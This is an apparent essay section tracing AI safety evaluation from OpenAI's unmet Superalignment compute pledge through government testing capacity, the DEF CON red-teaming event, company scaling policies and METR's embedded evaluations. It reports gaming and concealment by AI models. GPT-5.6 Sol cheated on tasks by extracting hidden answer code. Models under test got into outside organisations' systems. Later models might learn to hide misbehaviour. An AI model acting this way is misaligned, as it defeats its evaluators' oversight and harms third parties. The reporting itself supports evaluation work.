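Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* in Fortune, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused this team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took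 part in the decisions.

According to one source, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant a fifth of the compute in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team. But a research team that gets nearly all its compute in the final year can't do the early experiments that would show how to use it.

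Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. All spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

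Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, according to an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Some researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

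The magazine's percentage seems to refer to all of OpenAI's compute, while the pledge was a share of what the company had in July 2023. If its compute had doubled since then, 2 per cent of the new total would be 4 per cent of the old one, still far short of 20. This shortfall agrees with what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier, though some of the same people may have spoken to both Kahn and the magazine.

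### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing it was giving to safety research. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), linked to the Superalignment announcement and Kahn's article.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what it had said the previous July (quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*,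 2024). Neither news report gives a figure for the compute that safety work had actually received.

OpenAI had some grounds for saying that the compute was never for one team alone, since the 2023 announcement expected many teams to contribute. But Altman's version also broadened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to "safety efforts". Under that description, OpenAI could count the tests and refusal training that every new product needs, which the announcement had described as separate work. A company that counts this broadly could probably reach 20 per cent without giving long-term research any more compute.

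The change also matched what OpenAI's leaders wanted from safety work. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn described their approach as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models under development. The decisions that left the Superalignment team short of compute may therefore have helped release testing, but OpenAI has published no figures that would show whether they did.

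### What a fifth of 2023's compute is worth now

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as worded, and doing so has become much easier. Suppose that by July 2023 it had secured enough chips for ten training runs the size of GPT-4's each year. A fifth of that capacity over four years would be eight runs. Lee estimates that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month, enough to finish all eight in about ten days.

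The *New Yorker* put the pledge's potential value at more than $1 billion, or at least $250 million a year if OpenAI spread it evenly over four years. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A $1 billion pledge, delivered in full and on time, would have equalled 5 per cent of that spending in 2024 and less than 3 per cent in 2025. A pledge of a fixed share of each year's compute would have grown as OpenAI's compute did.

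Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have made a comparable pledge in 2023. Neither they nor OpenAI seem to have disclosed in 2025 or 2026 what share of their compute went to safety research or to testing models before release.

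## What the US and UK governments had by comparison in 2023

OpenAI could pledge a fifth of its compute because it already had the chips, and it had its own models to run on them. In the first half of 2023, the US and UK governments had no frontier model and, as far as public records show, no team that could test one. They asked the companies for help, and between May and July the companies agreed to take part in a public hacking event, give the UK early access to their models, and test their future models for several kinds of danger.

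### One researcher among 1,500 civil servants

On 24 April 2023, about six weeks after GPT-4's release, the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Bard. Testing them for danger was at most part of the plan. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services starting within six months. Donelan said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability so that people and businesses would trust the technology enough to use it.

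By June, Sunak was presenting the same £100 million as funding for AI safety. He told technology companies that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government" (Sunak 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). The government hasn't published how much of the money went to testing models that year.

Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became the taskforce's chair in June. In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak described the taskforce as "empowered with authority and agility", but it had no power to delay a company's release.

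Hogarth found that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the taskforce and had about 1,500 civil servants, employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth published the staffing figure on 7 September in the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) and repeated it in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, a year after his arrival.

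Hogarth had a reason to stress how little there was before he arrived, since it made his own progress look better. But he named the researcher, and the government published the figure even though it embarrassed one of its own departments, so the figure is probably right. It covers only that department, and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, doesn't publish how many AI specialists it has.

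The September report puts the research team's combined experience at more than 50 years after 11 weeks of hiring. Some recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft, and Yarin Gal, a professor at Oxford, was to join as research director. *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) gives a figure of 150 years by the end of October. Combined experience is an awkward measure because one professor with 20 years adds nearly as much as seven people like Rajkumar. If the average was five years, the September team had about ten people.

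The taskforce had no large computer of its own. It worked with the data science team at the prime minister's office to get its researchers enough compute for fine-tuning and for studying models' inner workings. The government had set aside about £900 million for a supercomputer and a shared research resource. Computer Weekly reported that the first part of that resource, a computer in Bristol called Isambard-AI, was still unbuilt in the autumn.

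### NIST's framework and its staff

The closest American equivalent was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. Congress had ordered it in a 2020 law, and more than 240 organisations had contributed comments.

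NIST's voluntary framework helped organisations identify, measure and manage the risks of an AI system. A hospital that wanted a chatbot for its patients could use it to list who might be harmed, choose how to measure the chatbot's mistakes and decide who would deal with them, but would still have to write the test questions. A company that wanted to know whether its model could help make a weapon would have found no ready-made test in the framework. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, described NIST to Congress as a "non-regulatory agency" making the most of its "limited resources" (Tabassi, 2023, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*).

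NIST had experience running tests. It had evaluated fingerprint systems since the 1960s, ran a long-standing comparison of face recognition products, and had built software called Dioptra for studying attacks on machine learning. Companies' language models were newer to it. In May 2023 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the agency aimed to apply the framework to systems like ChatGPT in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Setting Emerging Tech's Standards Dominates NIST's 2024 Goals* (2023). In June NIST set up a working group of volunteers to draft guidelines, including some on checking generative models before release. About 1,000 people had joined by October.

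The best public estimate of NIST's AI staff in early 2023 is about 22 people, a figure implied by a proposal from Anthropic, one of the companies NIST might have tested. In April, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) urged Congress to fund 22 more positions, which it said would double the staff working on AI programmes. The number is approximate because NIST's budgets sometimes combined AI with other subjects. In January 2024, Tabassi told a reporter there were "more than a dozen people on the team" (AP's *Insider Q&A*), but she and Anthropic may have been counting different groups.

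Anthropic found that NIST's AI staffing had been flat since the start of 2022, and that NIST was asking for only about $5 million more for its AI work in 2024. Anthropic wanted a $15 million increase, partly to pay for a voluntary central test facility where developers could catch faults before release. The company would have benefited from tests that its rivals also had to face, but its figures came from NIST's own budget documents. Budgets later grew, with Congress providing up to $10 million for a new US AI Safety Institute in the 2024 fiscal year, as FedScoop reported. In March 2024, NIST (2024) asked for 44 positions and $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards.

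There is no public sign that NIST could test an unreleased commercial model in the first half of 2023.

### Fifty minutes each at DEF CON

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), the White House also announced that seven developers, including those companies, would let the public attack their models in August at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. It described the event as "public assessments of existing generative AI systems" and stressed the value of testing "independent of government or the companies that have developed them".

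The event covered only existing models, so it couldn't show whether an unreleased model was safe to release. On a call with officials, a reporter asked whether it would continue as products changed or was just a snapshot. An official replied that it was "an important first step" (White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, 2023).

Non-profit groups ran the event on a platform built by Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers. The White House's science office helped design the challenge. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 165,000 messages, or about 74 per participant, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

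Each contestant had fifty minutes, as the title of CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* suggests. If everyone used all of it, the total was about 1,870 hours, near the top of the 500 to 2,000 hours estimated for GPT-4's outside experts. But the contestants split their time among eight models, or about 230 hours per model. Few contestants could have learned a model's typical behavior in under an hour.

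Competitors submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. The judges accepted 76 per cent of the attempts to get faulty mathematics from the chatbots, 61 per cent of those for false geography and 45 per cent of those for false legal information, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses*. These percentages don't show how often the chatbots made errors, because people submitted attempts they thought had worked and left out the many conversations that went nowhere.

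The challenge covered misinformation, privacy and harm to society (OODA Loop, 2024, *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*). It was closer to Anthropic's crowdworker study than to the weapons tests on GPT-4. The organisers gave the results to the companies, which then decided what to fix. Alan Mislove, a White House science official, wrote afterwards that the event showed outside red teaming could work at scale (Mislove, 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). It did work for everyday faults, but nobody at the event could have learned whether a chatbot could help a competent chemist make a weapon.

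### The promise of early access

In his June speech, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". On paper, this was the most valuable thing either government obtained in 2023, because access was the one part of evaluation capacity they could not buy.

The phrase "early or priority access" was loose, though. "Early" suggests access before the public has it, but "priority" could mean only being served first for a model already on sale, and the "or" let a company choose. Sunak didn't say whether the researchers would get the final version or an early one, whether they could fine-tune it, how long they would have, or whether the company would wait for their results. A week later it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share, according to TNW's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI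 and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

In September the taskforce described the access it had been promised as "deep model access", meant to ensure that its researchers were "not constrained" in evaluating models. It published no terms. Its own compute would let the researchers fine-tune models whose weights anyone could download, but to fine-tune GPT-4 they needed OpenAI's permission, which ARC had never received.

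The AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, reported in early 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release. It had been in operation for almost eight months by then, and GPT-4 had been on sale for nearly a year.

### The White House commitments of 21 July

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023. In the short public summary, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), they promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is more detailed and leaves much more room for discretion.

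The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", using independent experts among others. They were to give significant attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
- what models could do with tools, including control of physical systems
- whether models could copy themselves
- harms to society such as bias and discrimination

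GPT-4's outside testers had already covered most of this list, as OpenAI later pointed out, so OpenAI was largely promising to continue what it had been doing. The promise required more of Google, which had published no comparable tests of PaLM 2.

The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", and their examples of released models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. A signatory could have released a model as capable as GPT-4 that October, with almost no training to refuse dangerous requests, and skipped all the tests above without breaking the commitments.

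For models within scope, the companies designed the testing themselves. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out that they had not agreed on a common set of tests or benchmarks (*Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, noted that the companies hadn't explained how the results would affect a decision to release, for example whether senior managers had to see them first (*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). They also noted that the companies hadn't promised to have outside experts test the version about to be released. A few months earlier, ARC had tested GPT-4 without access to the final version.

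The companies committed to publishing reports on their safety evaluations, but could leave out results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. They would "work toward" sharing information about such capabilities with governments. They did not promise to give the US government a model to test. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and they were meant to last until such rules came into force.

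### The six components side by side

The table compares the companies between August 2022 and July 2023 with the governments up to September 2023. "Unknown" means there seems to be no public figure or account.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | UK government | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 75 credited with testing or monitoring, perhaps six of them mainly on tests; 41 named outside experts | About 160 staff in all; number of testers unknown; outside biosecurity experts | Unknown; ten staff on the extreme-risks paper | One frontier AI researcher in the technology department in June, perhaps ten by September | About 22 at NIST on all AI work (inferred) |
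| **Time with an unreleased model** | About seven months for GPT-4 | Up to a year for the first Claude | Unknown | None on record | None on record |
| **Model access** | Full | Full | Full for its own models | Promised in June; terms unknown | None on record before release; existing models at DEF CON |
| **Compute for testing** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Some, through the prime minister's data science team; amount unknown | Unknown |
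| **Methods** | Expert red teaming, automated tests, ARC's autonomy tests | Crowdworkers, model-written tests, expert study of biology | Automated red teaming, rule-based probing, a plan for extreme risks | Partly borrowed from outside partners | Voluntary framework; public red teaming |
| **Authority over a release** | Executives, with a joint board shared with Microsoft | Company leaders, who had held Claude back | Google's leaders for Bard; DeepMind's own role unknown | None | None |

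### How large was the gap?

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said AI was so complicated that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted him in the September report to disagree, and the evidence on staffing favours Hogarth.

Much of what the companies knew about dangerous capabilities came from people they had hired for a few hours or weeks. The British government hired some of the same people for its taskforce. The taskforce's first partners included ARC's evaluation team, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude, and the security firm Trail of Bits. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex, led Trail of Bits' work for the taskforce. Paul Christiano, ARC's co-founder, joined the advisory board. The taskforce also had enough money to hire such experts, with a budget more than 500 times the highest estimate of what OpenAI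 paid GPT-4's outside experts.

The companies' lead in safety evaluation was also smaller than their products suggested. If about six people at OpenAI spent nearly all their time testing GPT-4, a team of ten in Whitehall was not hopelessly small. In June, Anthropic (2023) told the US Commerce Department that there was "currently no robust and comprehensive process for evaluating today's advanced AI systems".

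Governments had one clear advantage over AI developers, which was their secret research on weapons. Britain and the United States both build nuclear weapons, and both have scientists who study chemical and biological threats. If a model suggested three ways of making a toxic compound, a university chemist could say whether they looked plausible, but a government chemist whose laboratory had tried all three would know which worked. Anthropic wrote in July that there was "a wealth of expertise within national security communities" to draw on for such tests, and wanted new, impartial organisations to run them between companies and governments. The director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser sat on the taskforce's board, which gave Britain a way to bring in that knowledge.

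Those advantages were of little use without a suitable model to test. An official who could spot every error in instructions for making a weapon could use ChatGPT like anyone else, but would mostly have learned how well it refused. Only OpenAI could supply a version with few safeguards, and it set the terms of access.

Hiring the companies' former staff and contractors also narrowed the gap in skill without making governments much more independent. These hires had gained their experience on models they saw with a developer's permission, and some of them might want that permission again. The taskforce argued that a neutral party had to develop the tests, or the companies would be "marking their own homework". But because access was by invitation, a company could still choose what to submit for testing.

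In early 2023, both governments therefore depended on the developers, much more because they lacked access and authority than because they lacked skilled staff. Britain went from one researcher to a small team that summer. But neither government had the right to see a model before its release or to block the release, and hiring could not give them those rights. Anthropic briefed US officials on its biology results that summer, but there is no public evidence that they could have repeated the tests themselves.

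## From temporary campaigns to standing evaluation teams, September 2023 to 2026

Since governments depended on the developers for access, most new testing after the summer of 2023 took place inside the companies. That September, Anthropic published rules on when it would test its models, and OpenAI began recruiting a permanent pool of outside red teamers. OpenAI set up a team to assess catastrophic risks in October. Google DeepMind published its own rules in May 2024.

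### Rules written before the test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling germs. Claude was at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but would not help an attacker much, because those abilities were too unreliable or added too little to what a search engine offers. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed a low-level ability to act on its own. Anthropic would then need stronger security and safeguards, and it accepted that it would have to pause training more powerful models if these were not ready.

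In October 2023, OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, initially led by Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. In December the team published a plan that let OpenAI's directors reverse executives' release decisions. The team would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place.

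Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework two months after its test results for Gemini 1.0. The framework defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and the company aimed to have it working by early 2025.

All three companies tied their testing to effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, OpenAI after every twofold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. A model with 64 times the effective compute of its predecessor would need three rounds of tests under Anthropic's rule, six under OpenAI's and two under Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test for progress from about three months of fine-tuning. The large differences between the intervals suggest that the companies were partly guessing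 how fast a dangerous capability could appear.

### Teams that outlast a release

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, also announced in September 2023, replaced one-off recruitment before major releases with a standing list of specialists. Members might work only a few hours a year, so the network gave OpenAI quick access to expertise but few extra hours of work.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team grew out of the biology project the company had described in July 2023. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of the team's work on four model releases. The team repeated the same tests on each model, which let it measure change. Within a year, Claude went from solving less than a quarter of a public set of hacking exercises designed for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of them. The team also wrote new exercises to check that Claude had not seen the answers in training.

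The team ran small experiments comparing people who had Claude with people who had only the internet, a comparison Anthropic had listed as future work in July 2023. People with Claude seemed to write better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from written plans.

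Anthropic let the US National Nuclear Security Administration test Claude for nuclear risks in a classified setting, which was one way to use the government's secret knowledge of weapons.

| New arrangement | Components it mainly added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Methods (a testing schedule) and authority (a promise to pause) | Anthropic could rewrite the policy |
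| Red Teaming Network | People | OpenAI decided when to call on members |
| Preparedness team | People, methods and authority (a maximum grade for release) | OpenAI graded its own models |
| Frontier Red Team | People and methods | No published power to stop a release |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Methods and authority (capability levels) | Almost a year to put into practice |

The companies' own staff already had access to the models. None of these arrangements included a published share of compute like the 20 per cent OpenAI had pledged for alignment research.

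### From fifty experts to more than a hundred

For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, about twice as many as for GPT-4. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, which partly answered the criticism that OpenAI had favoured English-speaking Westerners. They worked from early March to late June in four phases of 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. The first group used an early version that accepted speech and text but allowed only one exchange per conversation. The last group held live voice conversations through the iPhone app, close to what customers would use. With GPT-4, OpenAI seems to have left this stage of testing to its own staff.

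However, OpenAI released the text and image version of GPT-4o on 13 May, so that summer's red teaming took place after the model launched but before voice mode did. The testers also concentrated on speech, so a larger team doesn't mean that more people tested whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

GPT-4o's ability to speak introduced new faults, including rare cases in which the model unexpectedly imitated the user's voice. OpenAI built a classifier that compares the model's voice with the approved one and ends the conversation if they differ. In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation. The company also used the red teamers' data to create automated tests, as it had for GPT-4, and converted older written tests into speech. It acknowledged that a synthetic voice reading a test question might not sound like real users, who interrupt, mumble and talk over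 background noise.

By late 2026, companies were also publishing how their models measured against their thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. Anthropic also judged that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers.

The tests behind such judgements have quickly become outdated. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card for an earlier model that year, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were "fully saturated", meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The company therefore has to rely on its judgement.

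Testing time before release seems to have shrunk. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week, while someone who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its process more efficient. That is plausible for repeated checks, but automation can't speed up a specialist's search for unanticipated dangers in the same way.

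### METR's access since ARC's test

METR separated from ARC in December 2023 and had 20 staff by the following March, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, from one on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Developers cooperated in 12 of them. The second report, on GPT-4o, is dated August 2024, almost 17 months after the first. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it free use of their models.

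Outside testers' access improved in between. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), and the model's raw written reasoning. ARC had neither the final version of GPT-4 nor the chance to fine-tune the model. The list of what METR received doesn't mention fine-tuning.

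Better access did not produce a clear measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating:

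| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR, an outside evaluator, needed the developer's own numbers to reach it. Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

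Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and tested the model on five tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not check whether Anthropic had followed its own policy, or test the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

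The table compares these tests with ARC's, and with the investigation METR later carried out inside Anthropic.

| | ARC on GPT-4 | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | METR inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Before March 2023 | June 2026 | September 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| **Access** | Several early versions, no fine-tuning | Final and railfree versions, raw reasoning | API for ten business days | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
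| **Control over publication** | Non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI had to approve the text | Anthropic could review and edit | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

The British and American governments' AI safety institutes also tested some models before release. In November 2024 they published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and the strength of its safeguards. Both institutes also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic said it used their analysis in deciding the model's safety level. For these two models, the "early or priority access" that Sunak had announced meant access before release, but the agreements were voluntary and gave neither institute the power to delay a release.

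### Evaluators with office space

Testing a model before release can't settle every question about it. METR thought it a fairly good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. A later model that misbehaved much less might be better aligned, or it might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR argued that distinguishing between these possibilities requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

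In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, whereas evaluators could see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could not see customer data or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risk but could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could publicly question. Another evaluator, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, had less access and needed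 Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR published its first results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It thought Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

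The findings raised doubts about one of Anthropic's thresholds. In September the company had reported that its measures did not show a sustained doubling of its pace because of AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.6 times the old rate, so METR's estimate and Anthropic's report could both be right. But METR's range includes figures above and below 2, and readers can't check most of the evidence.

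On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR would examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce would look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire would study models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to see whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo won the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

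In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but argued that OpenAI had not given them the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's own description of "scoped rules of access" supports this criticism. Six people working for four months still provided far more outside labour than the 10 to 40 hours each expert spent on GPT-4, and this time the outsiders could study how training changed a model.

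### Thresholds that move

Companies can revise their rules, and some revisions have loosened them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind instead expanded its rules that September, adding a capability level for harmful manipulation.

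Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This weakened the policy's authority over the company's schedule, which had been its main addition in 2023. By 2026 two companies had safety rules that made allowances for pressure from rivals.

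In place of the old promise, Anthropic now relies more on published risk reports, which outsiders can criticise. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the first report, from February. It published two versions of its review, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside criticism therefore seems able to change how the company describes a risk, but it is harder to show that such criticism has changed a release.

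More testing also created dangers. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating got into other organisations' real computer systems.

Expertise is also scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in 2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that assessing systems of several AI agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". More staff can run more tests, but this does not make the tests better at predicting what happens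 after release.

### The case for improvising

The best defence of these arrangements is that waiting for mature methods would take too long. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that rigorous risk management for AI could easily take decades to develop. He compared the companies' commitments to an early version of a product, released so that its makers can find and fix its faults. On this view, vague wording matters less than how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. Karnofsky had a personal interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

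The history of outside testing supports him. In under four years, METR's access grew from early versions of GPT-4 to internal data and staff interviews, though no law required it. Anthropic also argued that planning tests and thresholds in advance lets it move "faster, not slower", because a team that knows what to measure doesn't have to improvise before a launch. If so, companies have a commercial reason to keep paying for evaluation.

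Karnofsky's argument is less useful for assessing the changes of 2025 and 2026. A company revises its framework both when it fixes a badly designed test and when it removes an inconvenient promise, so the number of revisions doesn't show which it did. His comparison with products also overlooks that customers can stop buying a product that gets worse, while the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no such choice.

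METR has defended its own informal role in similar terms. It called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and wanted to try methods without the friction of formal oversight. But it warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. In November 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research called their new arrangement a pilot, the word METR had used for its 2023 tests.
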